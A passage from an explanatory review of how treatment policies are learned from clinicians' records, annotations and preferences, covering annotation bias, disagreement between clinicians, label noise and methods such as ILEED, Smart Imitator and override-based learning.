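Experts may also be wrong in a consistent direction, for example if they overestimate a drug they seldom use. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, look for a way to use annotations that tolerates such errors. They start from the doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the reward with importance sampling:

$$\hat v_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e)+\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\left(r_i-\hat R(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

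The first term is the reward model's prediction for the patient under the new policy. The second uses the patient's real outcome to correct the model's errors. Annotations can help train the reward model, form part of the correction, or both.

Suppose clinicians give a high dose to 20% of similar patients and a low dose to the rest, and a new policy always gives the high dose. The true survival rate on the high dose is 70%, but experts predict 90%. The reward model predicts 85%, partly because of the experts' annotations.

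If the annotations enter only the reward model, the initial estimate is 85%. Survival among the patients who actually received the high dose was 15 percentage points lower than the model predicted. These patients make up a fifth of the data and each has an importance weight of 5, so the average correction is $0.2\times5\times(-15)=-15$ points, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 70%.

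Suppose the evaluation uses the shared-weight method, with an annotation for every patient and equal weights. It combines real outcomes for 20% of patients with annotations for the other 80%, which gives $0.2\times70\%+0.8\times90\%=86\%$. Putting the annotations in the correction term of the doubly robust estimator also gives 86%, because that term then contains the experts' error it should correct.

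| Where the annotations enter | Effect of biased annotations | Effect of noisy annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling alone | Biased estimate | No bias, but can be more variable |
| Reward model only | No bias under the conditions below, but can be more variable | No bias under those conditions, but can be more variable |
| Correction only | Same bias as importance sampling alone | No bias, but can be more variable |
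| Reward model and correction | Same bias as importance sampling alone | No bias, but can be more variable |

The method protects the estimate from biased annotations only if researchers know the behaviour policy's probabilities and clinicians gave each treatment the new policy might choose to at least some patients. If no patient in the example had received the high dose, there would be no real outcomes to correct the reward model, and the estimate would stay at 85%. The method therefore can't correct experts' mistakes about treatments that clinicians never tried, which is where annotations are most valuable.

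In simulations of a mobile health programme and of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues found that biased annotations did much more damage than noisy ones. Using annotations only in the reward model matched or beat the best alternatives as the bias grew, even when the reward model was poorly specified.

Another test of the estimators used real MIMIC-IV records of patients who received intravenous potassium. The data came from patients without kidney disease, and the policy being evaluated was how doctors treated patients with kidney disease, who usually get lower doses. The outcome was whether potassium was in the normal range two hours later.

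The annotations came from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model, which predicted potassium levels after other doses. With 100 annotations, the estimator that used them only in the reward model had the lowest error. The shared-weight method had the highest error, which suggests that the annotations were biased.

The reference value for this test was the average observed outcome, apparently among the patients with kidney disease. Kidney disease affects how the body handles potassium, so part of each estimator's apparent error could come from differences between the two groups of patients. The test also involved only one dosing decision, and Mandyam and colleagues leave sequences of treatments to future work.

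Neither of these studies used annotations from practising clinicians. Their results show how much a given level of bias would matter, but it is still unknown how biased clinicians are when they predict the effects of treatments they didn't give.

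## What disagreement and error among clinicians do to learning

A policy learned from clinicians depends partly on which clinicians supplied the data. If two doctors would judge the same patient differently, a model trained on one doctor's judgments will differ from a model trained on the other's. How much this matters depends on how often and why clinicians disagree.

### Eleven consultants and sixty records

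Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, trained a separate model on the grades that each of 11 intensive-care consultants from one Glasgow hospital gave to the same 60 hourly patient records. Each record contained six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, blood oxygen saturation, mean arterial pressure and heart rate. The grades ran from A for a relatively stable patient to E for severe cardiovascular instability. The consultants judged how ill each patient was rather than how to treat them, but many treatment decisions start from that judgement.

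The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They matched their own consultants' grades on 50% to 77% of held-out records. Agreement within the Glasgow data was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.383.

The researchers then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive and half from the last hour before a death. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (0.174 across all models) than about those who died (0.267).

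These last figures measure agreement between models, not between the consultants themselves. Each model had only 60 training records, so two models trained on different samples of the same consultant's grades would also disagree sometimes. But small samples can't explain all of the disagreement. Two of the consultants seem to have applied fairly consistent rules, since each one's model reproduced that consultant's grades well. Yet one gave the middle grade to 2 of the 60 records and the other gave it to 22, and their models had a kappa of only 0.27 on the Swiss patients.

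A common way to handle such differences is to train on the majority grade. This scored 0.254 on the Swiss data, where the score is roughly the share of patients classified correctly. Taking the majority only among consultants whose own models had scored above 0.7 in Glasgow raised the score to 0.438, better than almost every individual consultant's model. The researchers recommend checking whether a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

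I think the evidence for this recommendation is weaker than the two scores suggest. A prediction counted as correct only if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died, so a rule that graded everyone A would have scored 0.5. Consultants seldom used E, and majority voting probably made it rarer. In a second test, which averaged predictions over five hours and accepted less extreme grades, the selective majority was only slightly better than the full one. The correlation between a consultant's learnability and the model's performance in Bern was 0.51 in the first test but −0.51 in the second. With 11 consultants, either correlation could be due to chance.

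Learnable labels can also be wrong. A consultant who looked only at the noradrenaline dose would be very easy for a model to copy.

### Why agreement is higher on a finished stay

The three clinicians who graded discharge summaries for Tan and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.917, far closer agreement than the Glasgow consultants reached. Much of the gap comes from the difference in tasks. The clinicians who read summaries knew whether the patient had survived, which the grade encodes, whereas the Glasgow consultants had only six numbers from a single hour. Intensive-care doctors told the Glasgow researchers that they normally consider the trend over the previous five to ten hours.

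Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. Suppose two doctors each use five grades equally often, give the same grade to half of the patients and differ by one grade on the rest. Their ordinary kappa is 0.375, but their weighted kappa, which penalises the square of the difference, is 0.875. The same two doctors could therefore appear to barely agree in one paper and to agree very well in another.

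Clinicians given the same written information still disagree about borderline patients. Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, asked 228 anaesthetists from Denmark, England and India to grade the general health of 20 invented patients before surgery. At least 70% chose the same grade for only five patients. For another eight, 55% to 69% chose the most common grade, and for the remaining seven, fewer than 55% did. In these cases, answers were spread across neighbouring grades, and many clinicians also asked for more information or a physical examination.

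The same study gave each of the 20 cases to four language models, nine times per model. For some patients, a model gave the same answer all nine times, and that answer differed from the most common human answer. Repeating a question can show that a rater is consistent, but it can't show that the rater is right.

### What lies behind a disagreement

A doctor may slip, for example by misreading a chart, and would answer differently if asked again. She may have a settled view that differs from her colleagues', or know something they don't. A group of doctors may also share a mistaken belief, which causes no disagreement and so doesn't lower any of these kappas.

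Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, estimate how much some of these matter, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI-written answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in these judgements, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Few physicians, therefore, were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

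The other 81.8% mixes slips with physicians' differing views of particular cases. The data can't separate them because no physician judged the same case twice. Slips could be a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53% of the time. They also cite a review, *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025), in which 7 of 14 studies documented differences between clinicians that varied from case to case. Grading an AI's answer differs from choosing a dose, so the exact percentages may not carry over to treatment.

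### What random slips do

Suppose an expert's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but she records the opposite of what she meant in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons. If the model gives a probability $P$ that she prefers the better course, the data will show her preferring it at a rate of

$$\tilde P=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)$$

A program that doesn't account for the slips fits a reward gap of $\ln\left(\tilde P/(1-\tilde P)\right)$. The results below assume that 20% of labels are flipped and that there are enough comparisons to ignore sampling error.

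| True reward gap | Better course preferred, no slips | Better course preferred, 20% flipped | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 80.0% | 1.39 |

The order of the outcomes stays the same, so a policy that only had to pick the better of two guaranteed outcomes would still choose correctly. But large gaps shrink more than small ones, and no learned gap can exceed $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A true gap of 4 is twice as large as a true gap of 2, but the learned gap is only about 1.3 times as large.

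Differences between the learned and true rewards can change treatment when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose avoiding kidney failure is worth 4 and avoiding delirium, a period of acute confusion, is worth 2. Treatment A would prevent kidney failure in 60% of patients, and treatment B would prevent delirium in all of them. Treatment A is better under the true rewards, with an expected value of 2.4 compared with 2.0 for B. The learned rewards reverse that ranking, giving A 0.79 and B 0.99. The policy would choose A only if it prevented kidney failure in more than about 75% of patients, whereas 50% would be the threshold under the true rewards.

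The calculation assumes that the expert compared each complication with an uncomplicated course. If she also compared kidney failure directly with delirium, those answers alone would again give 0.99 for the true gap of 2, but her other answers imply a gap of $1.32-0.99=0.33$. No single set of rewards fits all these answers, so the learned rewards would depend partly on which pairs appeared most often.

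If the researchers knew the flip rate, they could reverse the formula to recover the true gap, but for large gaps the result is sensitive to small errors in the measured preference rate. A rate of 78.9% gives the true gap of 4, but 78% gives 3.4 and 80% gives an infinite gap.

Slips have a similar effect on a reward inferred from treatment decisions. Suppose doctors choose the better of two treatments 80% of the time, whether the alternative is slightly worse or lethal. If we ignore later steps and set the rationality parameter to 1, the Bayesian model described earlier infers a reward gap of 1.39 in both cases. The model assumes that doctors make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so it treats equally frequent mistakes as equally serious.

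Cloning is easier to protect from clinicians' slips. A policy that draws treatments in the recorded proportions repeats the slips, and at a rate of 20% per step it has a 2% chance of completing 18 steps without one. A policy that always gives the treatment recorded most often for the patient's state avoids them if there are enough records for each state.

The discussion so far assumes that slips are equally likely in either direction, which may be too optimistic. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined non-medical ratings of the kind used to train language models from human feedback. Raters who were less consistent across similar requests also rated requests as less harmful, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Clinicians' slips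 may not cancel out either. For instance, a tired doctor who leaves doses unchanged would tend to undertreat patients who are getting worse.

### What settled differences do

Suppose that, for patients in the same state, half of the doctors in a hospital give 2,000 mL of fluid and the other half give a vasopressor and no fluid. A model that predicts the fluid dose by minimising squared error will recommend 1,000 mL, which no doctor there would give. A model that outputs probabilities avoids this but can switch between the two approaches from one step to the next. If it picked one at random at each of six steps, it would keep to the same approach throughout in only about 3% of patients. Including earlier treatments in the state can help, because the policy can then continue what it started.

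When doctors are evenly split between two treatments, a single reward inferred from all their decisions gives the treatments equal value, even if each doctor strongly prefers one. Learning from pairwise comparisons has the same weakness. If 60% of doctors always prefer one treatment and 40% always prefer the other, the learned difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. A single, nearly undecided doctor who chose the first treatment 60% of the time would produce the same difference.

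Recording who made each decision or comparison lets researchers tell these situations apart. They can then fit a separate model for each clinician, as the Glasgow study did, though each model has less data to learn from.

### Why more data can entrench a shared mistake

If 60% of doctors give too little fluid in some state and the other 40% give the right amount, a policy that copies the most common treatment will usually learn the mistake, and more records make this more likely. With five patients in that state, the low dose is the most common choice 68% of the time. This rises to 85% with 25 patients and about 98% with 101.

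The same thing happens with comparisons. If 60% of answers favour the worse course, the learned reward is 0.41 higher for that course than for the better one. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.81, so a careful researcher would still have doubts. With 10,000, it runs from about 0.37 to 0.45, so the researcher would no longer doubt the ranking, even though it is still wrong. A system that asks for help only when its estimates are uncertain would also become less likely to ask.

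When doctors give some patients too little fluid, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that favors this mistake. A policy trained on that reward may also give too little fluid to new kinds of patients to whom the doctors would have given enough.

The treatment records would look the same if the 60% had been right and the other 40% had made a mistake, so the split alone can't show whether the majority is mistaken. Finding out takes a trial or evidence about outcomes, and outcomes in ordinary records have the confounding problems described earlier. High agreement between experts is not very reassuring for the same reason, since they may all be making the same mistake, and shared mistakes do the most damage.

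### What missing information does

Some disagreement arises because clinicians lack information about the case. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% of cases where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The physicians all read the same text, so they may have filled the gaps with different assumptions. Medical uncertainty made surprisingly little difference, possibly because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they don't know which treatment is best.

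Missing information clearly affects disagreement but explains only about 3% of its variation. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that their labels may be too coarse, because each label describes the whole question rather than the particular answer and criterion being judged.

The doctor at the bedside usually knows things that people who read the treatment record later do not. In the earlier example, a doctor withheld fluid from patients with crackles in their lungs, but the database did not record the crackles. Cloning and reward inference both led to wrong interpretations of her decisions, and comparisons could make these errors worse. An expert who compares two of these stays without knowing about the crackles may decide that the patient who got no fluid was undertreated, and mark the better decision as the worse one.

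Adding the missing finding to the record might help, but asking more reviewers would not, because they would all have the same incomplete chart. If the finding can't be added, it is better to let reviewers answer that they need more information than to force a choice, because a forced choice looks the same as a real preference in the training data.

### Experiments that vary the expert's competence

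Researchers can set a simulated expert's competence exactly and then measure what the program learns. In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025) did this with a program that made one decision per case and found out only whether that choice was right. When the program was unsure, it consulted an expert who was correct with a set probability. In one version the expert recommended an option, which the program always accepted, and in the other she penalised options she would not have recommended.

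The tasks involved labelling documents and videos, not medicine. The table gives results for one learning algorithm on one dataset. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing correctly, so lower is better.

| Expert's accuracy | Regret when the expert recommends | Regret when the expert penalises |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 111.4 | 101.4 |
| 40% | 134.2 | 119.3 |
| 60% | 175.2 | 127.1 |
| 80% | 136.8 | 139.9 |

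The least accurate expert produced the best results in both versions. Seraj and colleagues explain that an accurate expert keeps steering the program towards known good options, so the program explores less, while a poor expert's random suggestions make it try more. On another dataset, the expert's accuracy hardly mattered when the same algorithm received recommendations, and regret stayed between 120.9 and 122.8.

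The theoretical bound on regret falls as the expert becomes more accurate. The experiments don't contradict this, because the bound is only an upper limit, but they show that it can be a poor guide in practice.

I doubt this finding applies to learning from unreliable doctors. The program could try a wrong label and learn from the result with almost no harm, but in a hospital the equivalent is giving a patient the wrong treatment. A program that learns offline can't explore at all.

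*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests a method, explained in the next section, that estimates how far to trust each expert and can reverse the answers of someone who is reliably wrong. Five simulated experts compared attempts at a simulated walking task. Each expert was reliable, answered at random, or tended to prefer the worse attempt. Random answers mainly made the results more variable, and collecting more answers did not make up for poor ones. When only a few comparisons were available, replacing a random expert with one who was usually wrong improved the result in three of four matched tests. The method probably couldn't correct a mistake that most experts share, because it would have too few correct answers to show that the majority was wrong.

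Clinical experiments of this kind are less common. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tests an offline method for diabetes treatment that learns from patients' preferences. The researchers reversed different shares of the preference labels, and performance fell markedly only when every label was reversed. They suggest that offline learning's built-in caution kept the policy close to the recorded treatment. This protects patients from bad labels but could also limit how much good labels improve the policy. The experiment also simulated patients' mistakes rather than clinicians'.

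Other recent clinical simulations address different questions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways of choosing when to ask for feedback on insulin doses. For three virtual patients, asking when the program was most uncertain worked better than asking at random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to label its simulated cases and deliberately leaves out clinician disagreement and conflicting records to make the effects of reward design easier to isolate.

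### Disagreement worth keeping

Two doctors may disagree about whether a drug improves survival. At least one of them is wrong, and a good trial could show which. They may instead agree that an operation would give a frail patient a few more months, most of them in hospital, but disagree about whether the operation is worth it. More data on survival would not settle this, and neither doctor has to be mistaken.

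Averaging is a poor way to handle the second disagreement. Suppose 52% of clinicians would operate and 48% would not. A policy that maximises the average reward recommends the operation to every such patient, and the minority view has no effect. With 400 answers, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so asking another 400 clinicians could easily reverse the recommendation for everyone.

A better system would keep both options and show the trade-offs of each, so that the patient can choose. Researchers could do this by fitting separate rewards to the two groups of clinicians. Sylolypavan and colleagues accept that some differences between their consultants may be valid and clinically useful, and that even their selective majority vote can discard them.

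Some apparent differences in values come from the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters asked for the more "helpful" answer may interpret "helpful" as informative, supportive or practical. Similarly, clinicians asked which patient's course went "better" could judge by the shorter stay or by how well the patient managed at home. Each clinician could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret it differently. Asking about length of stay and recovery separately would reveal this, and would also show whether they disagree about what happened to the patient or about what matters most.

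## Estimating which clinicians and decisions to learn from

If some clinicians treat patients better than others, a policy should learn mostly from the better ones. Researchers have to estimate who these are, because hospital records don't include that information. Some methods compare clinicians' decisions with each other, and others use patient outcomes.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

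In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) introduce ILEED, a method that learns a policy and each demonstrator's skill at the same time. It needs each demonstration labeled with who provided it, but it doesn't need rewards, outcomes or rankings. They tested it on games and a robot arm, not in medicine.

ILEED gives demonstrator $i$ a skill level between 0 and 1 in each state:

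$$\rho_i(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(s)\cdot\omega_i}}$$

The vector $f(s)$ describes which skills the state requires, and $\omega_i$ describes how good the demonstrator is at each of them. The model treats a demonstrator's choices as a mixture of the best policy $\pi^*$ and random choice among the $|A|$ available actions:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Training adjusts the policy and both sets of vectors together to maximise the probability of the recorded decisions. If every skill level is fixed at 1, the method is ordinary behavioural cloning.

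Suppose there are five possible doses. For patients in the same state, Doctor A gives the medium dose 84% of the time and each of the others 4% of the time. Doctor B gives the medium dose 52% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. ILEED can explain both doctors' choices with a best policy that always gives the medium dose and skill levels of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Cloning the two doctors from equal numbers of records would produce a policy that gives the medium dose only 68% of the time.

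But the same records fit equally well if the best policy gives the medium dose 84% of the time and the skill levels are 1 and 0.5. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can rule out such alternatives under certain conditions. The main ones are that the researchers already know which skills each state requires, and that these requirements overlap enough for a demonstrator's skill in some states to limit what it can be in others. In practice, the program has to learn these requirements from the same data.

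ILEED's largest gains over cloning came with simulated demonstrators. In a grid world with obstacles, where one of ten demonstrators was competent and the others acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1 and cloning scored 0.18. The human data came from six people who guided a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a version of cloning with memory. When both methods used all the demonstrations, they tied at 78.0%.

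Letting skill vary between states helped in only one of the experiments. In that experiment, each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at a different task and acted at random 99% of the time in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. A hospital version could in principle learn about fluids from one doctor and ventilation from another.

ILEED's main weakness for medicine is that it represents low skill as random choice. Suppose eight of ten doctors always give a dose that is too low, and the other two always give the correct medium dose. If the data contained only this state, the best-fitting model would make the low dose the best policy and assign a skill level of 1 to the eight doctors and 0 to the two who are right. Those two would count as choosing at random even though they always choose the same dose. A doctor who responds to something missing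 from the record, such as crackles in the lungs, could also get a low score, because her treatment varies between patients whose records look the same.

### Flagging poor decisions by what happened next

In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) judged decisions by the patient's next measurements instead of by agreement between clinicians. They used real treatment decisions for 12,305 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and 1,601 patients with type 2 diabetes at a hospital in Singapore.

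They start from the premise that a rule for clearly poor decisions is easier to write than a rule for the best ones. They worked with clinical experts to write two alternative rules for sepsis and one for diabetes. The diabetes rule includes HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over roughly the past three months.

| Rule | What triggers a flag at the next step |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, fixed limits | SOFA has risen, lactate has risen to 4 or more, and mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80 |
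| Sepsis, compared with similar patients | More signs of deterioration than the average for similar patients, counting a rise in SOFA, a rise in lactate to above 2, and a fall in mean blood pressure to below 65 |
| Diabetes | HbA1c and fasting glucose have both risen |

The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Clone the flagged decisions to get a poor policy.
2. Train a good policy on the unflagged decisions by adversarial imitation with two discriminators. One learns to distinguish the policy's choices from the unflagged decisions, and the other learns to distinguish both of these from the flagged ones. The policy improves when the first discriminator fails and the second succeeds.
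3. Mix the two policies' choices in equal parts, and clone the mixture to get a middling policy.
4. Apply all three policies to the recorded states of a separate group of patients. Fit a reward that gives the good policy's choices the highest total and the poor policy's choices the lowest, using a loss like the Bradley–Terry one.
5. Train the final policy on this reward by deep Q-learning.

In the fourth step, each patient's three courses contain the same recorded states and differ only in the treatments, so a course can't receive a higher reward because its patient started out healthier. But the states don't change in response to the new treatments, so this step adds no evidence about what those treatments would have done. The information about which treatments are good comes almost entirely from the flags.

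The sepsis results below are retrospective estimates. The effective sample size here counts treatment decisions, not patients.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.40 | 37,915 | 21.4% |
| Deep Q-learning with hand-written rewards | 3.47 | 1,266 | 14.8% |
| Imitation method that also used the comparison rule | 7.44 | 251 | 18.3% |
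| Smart Imitator, fixed limits | 19.66 | 733 | 12.2% |
| Smart Imitator, comparison rule | 20.40 | 860 | 11.9% |

The main result is a 19.6% reduction in estimated mortality relative to the deep Q-learning policy, or 2.9 percentage points. The estimate is based on the equivalent of about 2% of the test decisions. It also depends on converting expected return to mortality, and a later section covers how reliable that conversion is.

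For diabetes, the outcome was the share of patients with an HbA1c of 7% or more at the end of treatment. The estimated share was 58.2% under Smart Imitator, 66.4% under the best competing method and 73.6% under the clinicians. The effective sample size was 302 out of 5,452 decisions.

### How far the results depend on the flagging rule

The two sepsis rules gave nearly the same results, so the exact limits seem to matter little. But both rules use the same three measurements, taken one step after the decision, so they could share the same errors.

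The comparisons with other methods are more informative. The deep Q-learning policy used intermediate rewards similar to the fixed limits, and the competing imitation method used the comparison rule itself. Both had higher estimated mortality than Smart Imitator. If the estimates are right, the later steps of the algorithm improved on the rule alone.

The flags can still be misleading because they record what followed a treatment, not what it caused. Perera and colleagues intended the comparison rule to penalise a treatment only when a better one was available, but the rule compares each patient's deterioration with the average for similar patients rather than comparing treatments. If that average is 0.4 signs of deterioration, any patient with at least one sign triggers a flag, whatever the doctor did.

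Suppose 500 patients have similar records, and doctors give a high dose to the 100 who look worst at the bedside. Of these, 40 deteriorate, but 60 would have deteriorated on a low dose. Of the 400 patients given a low dose, 40 deteriorate. The high dose makes up half of the 80 flagged decisions but only 60 of the 420 unflagged ones, or 14%. The learned reward would therefore probably favour the low dose, even though the high dose prevented deterioration in 20 patients. Perera and colleagues say that their design reduces bias from unobserved factors, but in this example the flags introduce that bias.

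A short time step can also favour treatments with quick effects. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes, so a patient who gets one is less likely to have low blood pressure at the next step. Both final sepsis policies recommended more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Perera and colleagues cite clinical trials in support of this, but the rule could have produced the same preference even if the extra doses didn't improve survival. The rule would also miss slower harms, such as fluid building up in the lungs a day later.

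The diabetes result depends more directly on its rule because both the rule and the outcome use HbA1c. Blood sugar can also rise because a patient has stopped taking her tablets, and the rule then flags a prescription she didn't follow.

### When a clinician's aim changes during a case

Smart Imitator learns one reward for the whole course of treatment. A doctor treating septic shock may give fluid to raise the patient's blood pressure and, two days later, try to remove the excess. A single reward can represent both goals only if the recorded state shows which stage the patient has reached.

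Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a doctoral dissertation, develops methods that let the aim change during a case. (Apprenticeship learning is a broad name for learning policies from demonstrations, usually by inferring a reward.) One of them, called THEMES, works as follows:

1. Divide each trajectory into stretches in which the measurements follow a similar pattern over time.
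2. Sort the stretches into groups according to which aim best explains the clinicians' decisions, and fit a policy to each group. Alternate between sorting and fitting until the groups settle. The policies use the offline imitation method from Jarrett and colleagues described earlier.
3. Use what the policies reveal about the decisions to adjust the boundaries between stretches, and repeat.

Islam tested how well this predicted clinicians' decisions in three sets of hospital records on preventing septic shock: MIMIC-III, CCHS and the Mayo Clinic's. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly distinguishing the recorded treatments.

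| Method | MIMIC-III | CCHS | Mayo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aim for every patient | 0.635 | 0.553 | 0.640 |
| Several aims, each fixed for a whole stay | 0.779 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Stays divided into stretches, one aim | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.633 |
| Stays divided into stretches, several aims | 0.929 | 0.608 | 0.606 |
| THEMES, which also adjusts the boundaries | 0.935 | 0.614 | 0.645 |

On MIMIC-III, dividing the stays into stretches improved prediction a great deal, but only when the stretches could have different aims. The gains on the other datasets were tiny. Better prediction doesn't prove that any doctor's aim changed. A model that can switch policies during a stay would also fit the records better if a colleague with different habits took over for the night shift.

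A second method, HALIDE, adds a weight for the quality of each demonstration. Islam's main application was a tutoring system in which students chose how to work through problems. The weight there was $\sigma(\alpha z)$, where $z$ is how many standard deviations a student's learning gain was above average. With $\alpha=1$, a student one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 0.73 and one equally far below gets 0.27, so poor demonstrations still contribute, but less.

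In the hospital records, the weights made poorer demonstrations more useful, but not always useful enough to include. On MIMIC-III, training on all the demonstrations gave an AUC of 0.874 with weights and 0.858 without. The standard deviation was about 0.11 in both cases, so this difference could easily be chance. On CCHS, HALIDE reached an AUC of 0.700 when trained on all the demonstrations, while a weighted model trained only on those classed as expert reached 0.742.

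A good outcome doesn't mean that every decision before it was good or even mattered. A third method, CCHAL, therefore spreads each trajectory's quality rank over its individual decisions, then gives more weight to those on which expert and non-expert demonstrations differ. For example, it would treat starting a vasopressor in some state as critical if doctors did so in 80% of expert cases but only 30% of non-expert ones, and would give that decision less weight if both rates were 50%. A Bradley–Terry loss also trains the reward to separate expert trajectories from failed ones. Islam reports that CCHAL beat every method it was compared with on the CCHS and Mayo data.

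This way of finding critical decisions treats a state as routine if all the doctors make the same mistake there, because their decisions don't differ. The two groups could also differ because the patients with poor outcomes were sicker and needed different treatment. Islam warns that quality rankings may reflect clinicians' experience and the mix of patients they treat.

The clinical scores measure agreement with recorded treatments, so they don't show whether patients would do better. The dissertation's only trial with people took place in a classroom, where a simpler imitation policy improved students' test scores compared with teaching that didn't adapt to them.

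### Five reasons for an override

Once a hospital uses a recommendation system, clinicians' responses to it become another source of evidence. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for learning from these responses in the long-term care of conditions such as heart failure.

A clinician can accept, modify or reject a recommendation. If she replaces it with another treatment, the two treatments form a preference pair. A modification also shows the direction of the change she wanted. For instance, if the system suggests 20 mg and she prescribes 10 mg of the same drug, she probably found the drug acceptable but the dose too high.

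The same override can mean very different things depending on the reason for it, and the framework distinguishes five.

| Reason | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says she hasn't been taking her tablets, which the record omits | The description of the patient's state |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The reward |
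| Workflow | There is no time to explain a new drug at this visit | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The description of the clinic's rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient instead | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

Clinicians rarely state why they override a recommendation, so a classifier has to infer the reason. It can use the treatment they chose instead, since a change of dose suggests context or judgement, while a referral suggests protocol or capability. It can also use the clinician's past overrides and how more capable colleagues responded to similar recommendations.

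### Capability and the sharpness of preferences

The framework gives each clinician a capability score $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The score can change as she gains experience. It enters a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(\text{recommended})-R(\text{default})]}},\qquad \beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa$$

The default is what the clinician would have done without the recommendation. A higher $\beta(\kappa)$ means that she chooses the better option more reliably.

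To illustrate, let $\beta_0=0.5$ and $\beta_1=2.5$, and compare two clinicians.

| Clinician | Capability | Sharpness | Accepts advice that is better by 1 unit | Accepts advice that is worse by 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.9 | 2.75 | 94% | 6% |
| Inexperienced | 0.2 | 1.0 | 73% | 27% |

An experienced clinician's override is therefore stronger evidence that the advice was poor. It also carries more weight when the program updates the reward.

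Capability in this framework is not quite the same as clinician quality. Singh and colleagues suggest dividing it into the ability to carry out a treatment and "alignment", a habit of pursuing long-term outcomes rather than billable activity. The reward can also depend on the payment contract, so a doctor who ignored the contract's poorly chosen targets for her patients' sake might get a low score.

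### When most clinicians reject good advice

Singh and colleagues designed the framework to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which a system stops making sound recommendations because many clinicians find them hard to carry out. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. These clinicians are unsure of their skill, so they refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A simple preference model would rank referral above starting the drug.

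The acceptance formula can't explain this pattern. If the drug is the better option and sharpness is above zero, every clinician accepts it more than half the time, however low her capability. With the numbers above, 35 inexperienced clinicians and 15 experienced ones would produce about 10 overrides. Even if all 50 decided by tossing a coin, the chance of 35 or more overrides would be about 0.3%.

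The formula fails here because it treats low capability as random choice. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug and refers every patient is choosing consistently, for a reason the formula leaves out. Referral may be the better option for her patients until she has learned to use the drug safely.

The framework can still reach the right answer by giving the experienced clinicians more weight. If all 15 accept the drug and the other 35 reject it, each experienced clinician has to count more than 2.33 times as much as an inexperienced one for the drug to win. With the sharpness values above, the ratio is 2.75, so the drug narrowly wins. If the experienced clinicians' capability were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the ratio would be 2.25 and referral would win.

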